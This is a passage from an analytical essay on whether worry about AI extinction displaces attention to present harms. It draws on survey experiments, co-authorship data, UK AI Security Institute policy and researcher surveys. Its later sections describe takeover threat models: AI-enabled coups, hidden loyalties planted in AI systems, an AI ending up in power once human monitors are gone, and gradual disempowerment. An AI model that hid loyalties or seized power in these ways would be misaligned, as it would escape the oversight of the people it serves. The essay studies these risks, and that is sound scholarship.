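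One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate risks, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the tone constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Across the three experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

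The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed. The adjusted P-value accounts for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

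| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
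| Impact if they happened | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happened | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates went up, although only the first is statistically clear. Distraction would have lowered them. People who hear that AI could end humanity may become warier of AI in general.

The fall of 0.42 is the exception, and it only just missed the usual threshold. Distraction is also most likely to show up here, because biased hiring software may seem less important to someone who has just read about the end of the world. The larger experiment in June did not reproduce the fall, but it recruited only Americans, so it can't rule out an effect on British readers. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the research as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes and Gilardi say more cautiously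 that they found no consistent evidence for it.

In June, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want to mobilise the public on AI, found a similar preference when they tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They report that concern rises when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, and that campaigns built on extinction have not produced lasting engagement. This evidence suggests that extinction attracts less public attention than present harms do.

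Ratings are a lenient test of crowding out, though, because participants don't have to choose between risks. A participant can give every danger a nine, but an editor who puts extinction on the front page has to move another story inside. The control group read no headlines, so comparing it with the extinction group doesn't show what readers lose when a story about extinction replaces one about faulty benefits software. Participants also rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about equally, which suggests that a ten-point scale is a poor measure of how much worse one outcome is than another.

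Reading five headlines once is also very different from seeing years of news coverage, and legislators have to consider committee timetables, party whips and lobbyists as well as their own worries. Researchers could better test the effect on newsrooms by counting stories about bias, surveillance and working conditions in the same newspapers before and after the surge in extinction coverage in 2023. To test the effect on the public, they could follow the same people for several months and ask them to divide a fixed sum among different AI problems. For now, the experiments suggest that a brief encounter with warnings of extinction is unlikely to have a large effect on most people's concern about present harms.

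### Two research communities that seldom write together

Testing the claim about research requires evidence of what scientists work on and who pays them. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, provide some of this evidence. They started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI safety or ethics. They searched these for 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, then had a language model check the matches. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

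Roytburg and Miller then measured homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, as the share of co-author links that join two people on the same side. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, it was 83.1%. The separate figures for each side were 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, which are lower because a link between the two sides counts against both. Together, the figures imply that of every 100 links, about 47 join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 join an author from each side.

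Few researchers connect the two sides. Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest co-authorship paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than from any conflict between the two sides. A clearer sign of distance is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled.

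The method also creates some of the separation, because it labels authors by the words in their papers. A shared paper counts towards each co-author's label, which pushes them towards the same side. Of the authors with two or more papers, 51% had used both vocabularies. The divide between camps is probably real, but many researchers' own work spans it.

Even if safety and ethics researchers never wrote papers together, that would not show that safety research had displaced ethics research. Displacement means that ethics research would have received more attention or funding if safety research had received less. Roytburg and Miller describe the distraction argument as one source of the tension between the fields, but they decline to judge whether it is right.

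Counts of conference papers give little support to the claim that attention to extinction crowds out work on present harms. The number of papers on ethics or safety rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, and over the whole period there were nearly as many papers purely on safety (2,874) as purely on ethics (2,959). An area growing this fast has room for both. Work on ethics might still have grown faster without competition from safety, and the totals don't show whether its share was falling by the end of the period. The counts also leave out much of STS scholars' work, which appears in journals and books.

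Grant records would be more informative, especially if they included rejected applications. A foundation would be displacing work on present harms if it turned down a study of welfare algorithms to fund one on deceptive AI. But AI ethics would lose nothing if a donor who cares only about extinction would otherwise have funded pandemic research. The collapse of FTX in 2022 is a natural experiment, because it suddenly ended the Future Fund's support for work on existential risk. If the two fields draw on the same money and people, ethics research should have gained some of both in the following years. Researchers could check this by tracing what the fund's grantees and applicants did next.

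### What governments dropped, and why

The British government's AI Safety Institute is a useful test of the claim about policy, because ministers publicly changed its remit. They founded it in November 2023, around an international summit on the most advanced AI and after months of headlines about extinction. If fear of extinction pushes present harms off the agenda, it should have done so then. But *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (DSIT, 2023), the science ministry's plan, named four areas for early tests: misuse, societal impacts, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Societal impacts included biased outputs, discrimination, privacy and effects on democracy. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promised to explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, as The Independent later recalled.

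A different government dropped bias from the institute's focus fifteen months later. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the organisation the AI Security Institute, the AISI whose tests of AI agents appeared earlier. His department said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gave both official reasons in its title, security and growth. Ministers expected better security to raise public confidence in AI, which would increase its use and help the economy. On the same day they announced an agreement with Anthropic to use AI in public services and promote growth.

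Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with dropping a subject from its remit. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, was "deeply concerned". In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute, a critic of concentrated power, interpreted the change as a turn towards defence and national security. Fortune (2025) compared Kyle's remarks with the new American impatience with caution about AI. None of these reactions attributes the change to fear of extinction.

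Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that other programmes in his department were already dealing with bias, including one called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He also said that the country could not ignore risks that came "from the models themselves", rather than from people misusing them. So the change dropped bias but kept loss of control. But Kyle did not mention extinction in the letter or the announcement, and he justified the change on grounds of security and growth.

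The change also shows that "present harms" is too broad a category. It created a new team, run jointly with the Home Office, to work on fraud and child sexual abuse, which are harming people now, but it dropped discrimination. Criminals or hostile states cause the harms that gained attention, while biased decisions often come from employers, companies and public bodies using AI much as they meant to. A government may find biased decisions more awkward to investigate, particularly when it wants those same organisations to adopt AI faster.

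The AI Security Institute's later work mostly fits this pattern. Its first grant fund offered up to £200,000 per project for protecting critical industries, preventing misuse, and keeping AI under oversight and control, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. But the institute has also published a large study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people, so it did not abandon every social question.

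More money followed in October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) sets out three aims: spreading the opportunities of AI, helping British AI firms grow, and protecting the country from threats. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) counted £621 million in itemised spending, of which two-thirds went to four security programmes. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that AISI was to get an extra £120 million and a new biosecurity laboratory £100 million.

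It is hard to say how much of this spending is on existential risk, because research on controlling AI agents serves both purposes, and the announcement came after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had been involved in security incidents during testing. People who fear extinction have therefore probably gained from the turn to security. But they have gained little power, because the 2023 plan said the institute was not a regulator and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. The journalist Ros Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder.

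Governments elsewhere have made similar changes. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* that several of the safety institutes founded after the 2023 summit have since become security institutes. The United States dropped "safety" from its institute's name in June 2025, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Segun and his colleagues worry that powerful countries' focus on the technical side of safety will lead them to overlook social and economic effects, to which African countries are more exposed. They found that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute, and that only 26.8% of the African states measured had taken any concrete action on AI's safety, accuracy or reliability. Attention to extinction is therefore very unlikely to be the reason African governments have neglected present harms.

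The critics' best evidence concerns agendas. Experts on advanced AI narrowed the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which took present harms such as bias off a list that ministers read. Whether anyone lost protection as a result depends on whether those ministers also read broader reports.

Critics could also argue that the influence was indirect. Years of warnings about catastrophe may have led ministers to see AI's dangers as a matter for technical testers and the security services, which made it easier to hand responsibility for bias to somebody else. This is plausible, and the public record neither confirms it nor rules it out. The ministry's internal advice from the winter of 2024–25 would show which arguments officials used. Its accounts would show whether the Fairness Innovation Challenge and similar programmes received more money once AISI stopped working on bias. For legislation,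 researchers could compare how much committee time and how many amendments went to each kind of harm before and after 2023, both in countries where extinction was a prominent subject and in those where it was not.

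## What AI researchers worry about, and what the surveys can show

Many critics say that fear of extinction belongs to a small, well-funded community and that most AI researchers don't share it. Two large surveys seem to give conflicting evidence. In a University College London survey, about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. In a survey by AI Impacts, a Californian research group, the typical researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or something about as bad, at 5% or more. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of researchers and the second is an individual researcher's estimate of a probability.

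### What UCL asked, and whom

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Jack Stilgoe, describe the UCL survey in *What are AI researchers worried about?* Nobody keeps a list of the world's AI researchers, so they made one from arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before a journal has accepted them. They took 43,325 AI papers from January 2020 to February 2024, found 165,226 authors, and emailed a random sample of 99,516 in June 2024. The survey was in English, stayed open for a month and offered no payment.

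O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 finished it, or 5.3% of those invited. The team analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3%, keeping only completed surveys from people who had consented. Low response rates are common in surveys of scientists, but they can bias the results if the people who reply differ from those who don't, and the team assumes that they did differ to some extent. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and 81% were men.

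The best-known result comes from the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which drew 3,718 answers. Topic-sorting software proved unhelpful, so the team coded the answers by hand, reading each one and giving it up to three labels. One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories, which the team then refined to 51. Karanam, the main coder, accepts in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories, but thinks the team caught nuances that software would have missed. The paper doesn't report how often two people coding separately would have chosen the same labels.

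No single worry dominated. Malicious use was the most common, with 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Alignment and control made up 4.0%, concentration of power 3.9%, inequality 3.8% and existential risk 3.4%. About four people (0.1%) mentioned the lack of public participation in governing AI.

O'Donovan and colleagues treat the figure for existential risk as a corrective to AI safety's interest in speculative dangers. By that reasoning, their survey is also a corrective to the critique of concentrated power, since only slightly more respondents named that problem. Yet when asked directly, a majority agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. People can evidently hold a firm view about a problem without naming it as their greatest worry.

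### How the categories make the headline

A different grouping of the same answers gives a different story. The table adds up some of the UCL categories.

| Theme | Categories included | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Losing control of advanced AI | Alignment and control 4.0%, existential risk 3.4%, advanced AI 2.0%, safety 1.6%, disempowerment 1.0% | 12.0% |
| Who owns AI and who gains | Power concentration 3.9%, inequality 3.8%, profit-driven development 3.2%, technology companies 2.1% | 13.0% |
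| How people use AI | Malicious use 10.6%, misuse 9.9%, overuse 3.3%, uncritical use 3.0% | 26.8% |

Because an answer could have several labels, each sum is an upper bound on the share of people who raised the theme. The overlap may be modest, since nearly 25% of answers in the UCL paper mentioned at least one of the four categories about use, about two points below the sum of 26.8%. Across the whole list, the shares add up to roughly 137%, so most answers probably had one label and some had two or three.

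A newspaper could therefore accurately report that only 3% of AI researchers worry most about extinction, or that up to 12% worry most about losing control of AI. An opponent of Big Tech's critics could write that only 4% worry most about concentrated power, and a critic could answer with 13%. Any worry looks rare when a survey divides answers among about fifty categories. The average category had 2.7% of answers, so existential risk, which ranked sixteenth, was more common than most.

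The paper's grouping of the worries is also debatable. Its example of a worry about "advanced AI" comes from someone who called AGI the most interesting one, which doesn't express much alarm. Its example of "malicious use" blames armed forces and "profit-hungry corporations", among others, so another coder might have put it with the worries about power. That respondent also specifically said they did not fear a rogue AI. Someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to make a virus would presumably also have been put under malicious use, however many deaths they had in mind.

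Karanam says that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about control or alignment. She also found that about the same share of respondents in universities and in industry named existential risk, and suggests that the idea has spread well beyond Silicon Valley. This fits poorly with the view that only a small community shares these fears.

### Researchers and the public

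The UCL team expected researchers' opinions to differ markedly from the public's, and they did on the question of benefits. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reports that 54% of the researchers saw more benefits than risks, 33% saw the two as equal and 9% saw more risks. In a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey, 28% of the British public saw more risks than benefits. More than a third of the public thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers.

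Researchers and the public were much closer in their views on harms. When they chose from a list, both groups put disinformation, the use of personal data without consent and cybercrime at the top. After those three, the public worried about worse customer service, while researchers worried about people spending less time with one another.

The comparison is between researchers from 92 countries and the British public, although O'Donovan and colleagues found that British researchers held much the same views as the rest. It is also becoming dated, because public opinion has shifted. King's College London polled 2,055 British adults and found that the share who see more risks than benefits in AI had risen between 2023 and 2026, according to Roar News' *The Imminent Burst*.

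Researchers supported some limits on the AI industry. Two thirds agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world impacts. Only one in four would let companies train models on any publicly available text or images, and even among researchers working in industry, 43% wanted companies to get the creator's explicit permission. However, an earlier report on the same survey, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), found that researchers tend to hold the deficit model of the public. They wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning once the technology exists, whereas supporters of responsible innovation want the public involved while people are still deciding what to build.

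In the same survey, 51% of researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. Those who agreed were more likely to want AI developed as fast as possible. They were also more likely to worry about alignment or existential risk, and much less likely to name hype as their main worry (2%, against 10% of those who disagreed). The UCL paper concludes that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal technology", borrowing Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with half of them agreeing that AGI is inevitable, even given that the survey neither defined AGI nor gave a date for it.

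### The survey that asked for probabilities

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in the previous year at one of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results two years later in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked how likely it was that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and randomly gave each person one of three versions of the question to see how much the wording mattered.

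| Cause of the disaster in the question | Answers | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 41% |

The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version of the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that the first version had a median of 5% but a mean of 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers. These figures are still the standard reference. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) asked 241 AI models the same question and compared their answers with those of the 1,321 researchers.

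When asked to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

The AI Impacts and UCL surveys agree more about present and near-term dangers than the headlines imply. AI Impacts respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Misinformation ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by manipulation of public opinion (79%), authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations (73%) and worsening inequality (71%). Misinformation also topped UCL's list of possible harms, where 77% selected it. The figure for inequality was far higher than the 3.8% who mentioned it in UCL's open question,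 because AI Impacts respondents didn't have to choose between concerns.

### How both results can be true

A researcher could think there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually end humanity and be almost certain that it will fill the next election with fake videos. If UCL asked what one thing worried her most, she might well say fake videos, because they are already here, she can picture them, and she might be able to do something about them. If AI Impacts asked her for the probability of extinction, she would say 5%. Both answers would be honest, and if every researcher gave them, UCL would find nobody who worried most about extinction, while AI Impacts would still report a median of 5%.

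So UCL's 3.4% doesn't show that researchers think extinction unlikely, and the AI Impacts median doesn't show that they lose sleep over it.

The two results are in some tension. Someone who believed the 5% figure and ranked dangers by expected deaths (400 million for extinction) would put extinction first. Either few researchers rank their worries that way, which is likely, or many don't quite believe their own 5% estimate.

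Some evidence supports the second explanation. In an earlier study by Karger and colleagues, people who first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X" gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on her method that to her knowledge the effect has been found only once, and that a person who really meant one in a million would round to 0% or 1%, not 5%. Her point about rounding is good, but people don't hold a belief firmly if a change of wording can move it this far.

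The survey's answers have similar inconsistencies. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could destroy humanity, so respondents should have given lower numbers for the second version in the table than for the first. They gave slightly higher ones, although the gap is small enough to be chance. A larger discrepancy appeared when Grace and colleagues asked when machines would outdo people at everything. Respondents gave a 50% chance of this by 2047 when asked about all tasks, and by 2116 when asked about all occupations.

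### The dispute over method

In the UCL paper, O'Donovan and colleagues say the AI Impacts survey was "framed in ways that undermine the value of its findings". They argue that it treats researchers as having special insight into the future, though knowing how to train a neural network may not help much in predicting what societies will do with it. Asking for a probability of extinction also leaves no room for anyone who thinks that is the wrong question. They add that the survey hides the uncertainty and diversity normal in science, and that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk.

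Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* had reported similar complaints from some of the people AI Impacts invited. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part, partly because some required respondents to assume that machines would one day surpass people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it because the survey didn't specify how extinction would come about. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face pointed out that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Others mentioned that AI Impacts had received money from funders linked to effective altruism.

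Grace's defence of the sampling is strong. Her invitations described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. She paid respondents $50 to attract people with no special interest in the subject. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who said they had thought little or not at all about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Worried people being keener to take part can't have produced that result.

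Such an effect can be large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people who chose to attend a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI gave a median answer of around 50% to almost the same question before the event began.

The answer from people who had hardly considered the matter clears the survey of one kind of bias, but it also suggests that many respondents used 5% to mean "small, but I can't rule it out".

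Grace herself calls the forecasts rough, inconsistent and unreliable, and concedes that it is unclear how many respondents had literal extinction in mind and how many meant a severe loss of human power. She still thinks the guesses matter. People used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, and the survey disproves that. Governments also have to bet on some view of the future when they decide whether to speed up a technology or restrain it, and she would rather they used the guesses of thousands of informed people than those of whoever happens to be in the room.

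She criticises the UCL survey in return, saying that its response rate was 4% against 15% for hers, that it reported no attempt to reduce or measure bias from non-response, and that it dropped a fifth of its completed surveys. The comparison of rates is not quite fair, because her 15% counts everyone who entered any answer, while UCL's 4% counts only the responses it analysed. If we count everyone who finished, the AI Impacts rate is still much higher, at 14% against UCL's 5.3%.

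UCL's weakest criticism of the AI Impacts survey is that it hides uncertainty, since the paper reports the full spread of answers and discusses at length how wide it is. UCL's objection to the survey's framing still holds. A researcher who thinks the real danger is what employers will do with AI could not say so in response to the questions that made the news. She could say so in response to UCL's open question, but a coder then had to assign her answer to one of 51 categories. Both teams shaped which views their results could show, AI Impacts before the answers came in and UCL largely afterwards.

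### Are the people closest to AI the least certain?

UCL's paper draws one more conclusion, based on an idea from the sociology of technology. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998), who had studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, described how confidence in a technology varies with how closely people know it. The people who build a technology know its faults and have doubts. People one step away, who use or promote it without building it, are the most certain. People further off, or hostile to the whole enterprise, are also uncertain. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology, the middle group forms a trough.

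O'Donovan and colleagues say their results support the hypothesis that "distance lends enchantment", with more uncertainty among the researchers closest to AI. If so, ministers should discount the confident forecasts of executives and investors. The survey provides little support for that advice, which may still be good.

A test of the trough needs people at three distances and a measure of how sure each of them is. The survey covered researchers, and the team compared them with the public, but the comparison left out the middle group, which would include executives, investors and civil servants. The survey mainly shows that researchers disagree with one another, which doesn't mean that each of them is unsure. If half of a profession were certain that AGI was coming and half were certain that it wasn't, a survey would find wide disagreement even though no one was in doubt.

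When asked about training data, 5% of researchers and 25% of the British public answered "don't know", which is the closest thing to a direct measure of doubt. The difference fits MacKenzie's pattern, which allows for an uncertain public, but it fits equally well with the ordinary assumption that people who know more are more confident.

A survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, which the UCL paper summarises, found that 41% were "ambivalent" about AI, compared with 21% of the public. Here "ambivalent" means seeing both high risks and high benefits, and someone can be certain of both. The survey by Grace and colleagues, which the UCL paper criticises, provides better evidence of doubt. It found that 64% of researchers gave some chance to both an extremely good outcome and an extremely bad one, which shows uncertainty within individual researchers. Nobody asked executives the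 same question.

It is also unclear which researchers count as close to the technology. Companies build nearly all the leading models, while more than three quarters of UCL's respondents worked in universities and research organisations, so many of them may be a step away. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, eleven of them current or former staff of the leading AI companies. The company researchers took explosive progress more seriously than the academics did. Enchantment here seems to grow with closeness, although the sample is very small and researchers can expect explosive progress without being certain of it.

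When Myanna Lahsen studied climate modellers, she had the same difficulty telling the models' producers from their users. She also found that modellers were sometimes worse than users at spotting their models' shortcomings. If that is true of AI, the doubts of the people who build it aren't necessarily the best guide either.

### Other surveys, and newer ones

Both big surveys are old for such a fast-moving field. AI Impacts asked its questions in October 2023, and UCL closed its survey in July 2024. Both surveys were done before models were trained to reason step by step, and long before agents could do a day's programming. In October 2025, Grace described the results of a 2024 survey as "coming soon".

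It is also not obvious which way opinion would have moved. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, researchers' forecast for when machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task became 13 years earlier. Yet their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%.

The UCL paper describes two other surveys that give some evidence of what researchers want. In a survey of 475 AAAI members, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly, and 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. If many researchers expect AGI to come from some other method, this is consistent with UCL's finding that half think AGI is inevitable. The Pew Research Center compared 1,013 AI experts with the American public and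 found that the experts were more optimistic, but both groups wanted more regulation.

The newer study closest to UCL's question is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again. It surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. Asked which three of 24 risks most concerned them over the next five years, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% the centralisation of power, 22.1% disinformation, and 21.6% "dangerous capabilities", a category that covers both misuse and AI systems acting on goals nobody intended.

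Saeri and colleagues also asked for probabilities, so their study shows how far experts' worries can differ from their severity ratings within one panel. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but twentieth in severity. This may be partly because experts rated severity only for risks in their own field but chose their concerns from the full list.

The panel estimated that if organisations carry on as they are, the chance of catastrophe by 2030 is 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 18% for the centralisation of power. These numbers are less startling given the definition of catastrophe, which covers a million deaths but also a financial loss of $100 billion, which a single large hurricane can cause. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of about 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same date. The panel is also not a random sample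 of AI researchers, so its ranking can't simply replace UCL's.

AI experts' forecasts don't always differ much from other people's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) and the public. Respondents estimated the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median answer was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. But the public expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks much later, in 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters.

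The interviews by Field and colleagues are the best recent evidence of how researchers connect their fears. Twenty of the 25 researchers called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, though the interviewers had recruited some of them because they had written about it. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable systems for themselves. The most common concerns were the concentration of power and rapid progress in secret. These researchers thought a company that secretly used AI to build better AI would be dangerous partly because outsiders could neither see what the systems were doing nor stop the company.

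## Is concentrated power a separate problem from losing control of AI?

If an AI system escapes its owners, nobody is in charge, whereas a president who uses an obedient AI system to stay in office after losing an election still holds power. On that comparison the two problems are separate, and solving the first could worsen the second, because the president needs machines that reliably follow orders. Since 2024, however, several researchers who worry about existential risk have described catastrophes in which AI systems do not act against their operators' orders, and the damage depends on who holds power and whom they still need.

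### Slow catastrophes

People usually picture an AI catastrophe as a single event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, calls this kind of danger decisive and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event". She contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which smaller harms, usually discussed under ethics or social policy, build up until they pass a critical threshold. For example, in most countries, fake videos might destroy trust in the news, automated cyberattacks might make banks unreliable, and unemployment might empty the treasury. A pandemic that the world would once have survived might then do permanent damage.

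If Kasirzadeh is right, people working on misinformation may be reducing existential risk without seeing their work that way, and the case for prioritising rogue AI is somewhat weaker. But nobody knows how much social harm it would take to cause an existential catastrophe. Societies have survived mass unemployment, propaganda and bank runs before, sometimes all at once. The theory also gives a minister little help in choosing which harms to address, since any of them might contribute to a catastrophe.

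*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and his colleagues, offers a more specific mechanism. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's cooperation. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, a company needs workers and customers, and all of these people can refuse to cooperate. Once AI does the work, their refusal does the institution much less harm. Each replacement may make sense on its own, since a firm that keeps its human staff can lose business to one that doesn't. But a state that gets its revenue from automated companies has less reason to listen to voters, and those companies can use their wealth to lobby for rules that suit them. The paper argues that people could lose their influence over society this way without any sudden leap in what AI can do.

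Governments that get most of their revenue from oil are a rough precedent. Some political scientists think these governments are less accountable to their citizens because they tax them less, though others dispute the evidence.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one pathway in which AI spreads through the economy, people lose their paid work, and eventually they cannot afford to live. A laboratory can do little to prevent this by adjusting a model. Most of the prevention would have to come from how society adopts AI and supports people without jobs.

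STS scholars would recognise much of this as Beck's organised irresponsibility. But they might object to treating humanity as a whole as the loser. A warehouse worker whose shifts are set by an algorithm loses influence years before the warehouse's owner does, and the owner may prosper in the meantime.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's scenarios together, pointing out that such accounts assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. This is a strong assumption. Data centres need working electricity grids and AI companies need customers with money, so disruption caused by AI could slow its progress. People losing influence also keep their votes for a time, and campaigns against data centres suggest that some will use those votes.

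### Coups with obedient machines

People who seize power by force have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some coups have failed because too few did. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could remove this check once it surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Forethought, the research organisation that published the report, considers leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely plotters, and thinks they could succeed even in an established democracy.

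The report describes three risk factors. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to themselves, leaving no officials or military officers who could refuse their orders. Someone could hide a loyalty in a system that looks neutral, so an army might buy drones that later obey someone else. A few insiders could keep the most capable system to themselves and use it to plan better than everyone else.

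This scenario depends on alignment, so progress on alignment would help a plotter as well as everyone else. A misaligned AI would be unreliable in a coup, but a plotter might not discover this in time. A plotter who has replaced soldiers and officials with AI has few people left to monitor it, so an attempted coup could end with the AI in power instead.

Nobody has staged such a coup, and the argument rests on abilities that AI may not have yet. It also focuses on illegal seizures of power, so it leaves out the case that most worries the AI Now Institute, in which a company gains influence through lawful contracts with hospitals, schools and armies.

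### Amodei's essay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote prominently about the seizure of power in "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay of about 20,000 words published in January 2026. He warned that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that its institutions might not be ready (Kahn, 2026). The essay's central image is a "country of geniuses in a data center", which Amodei thought might be the most serious national security threat in a century (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). According to Semafor's summary, the AI might seize power itself, autocratic states might use it for repression, or individuals might use it to make biological weapons. Amodei also listed AI companies among those who might abuse such power, and admitted that this was awkward for the head of one to write.

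He wants democracies to stay ahead of autocracies without becoming careless. His proposals include controls on chip exports to China, research on safe AI, and laws that make companies more transparent. Kahn thought these proposals were a better reason to read the essay than its warnings.

Critics of the industry have grounds to distrust the plan for democracies to keep their lead in AI. The AI Now Institute had already listed the race with China among the stories that protect AI companies from regulation. To counter power seized abroad, the plan would concentrate power in a handful of domestic firms, including Anthropic. In February, Amodei told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). Someone plotting to seize power at home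 would want the same weapons. Amodei can fairly answer that an autocracy with the best AI would be worse, but this answer assumes that the leading democracy stays democratic.

### Shared problems in two literatures

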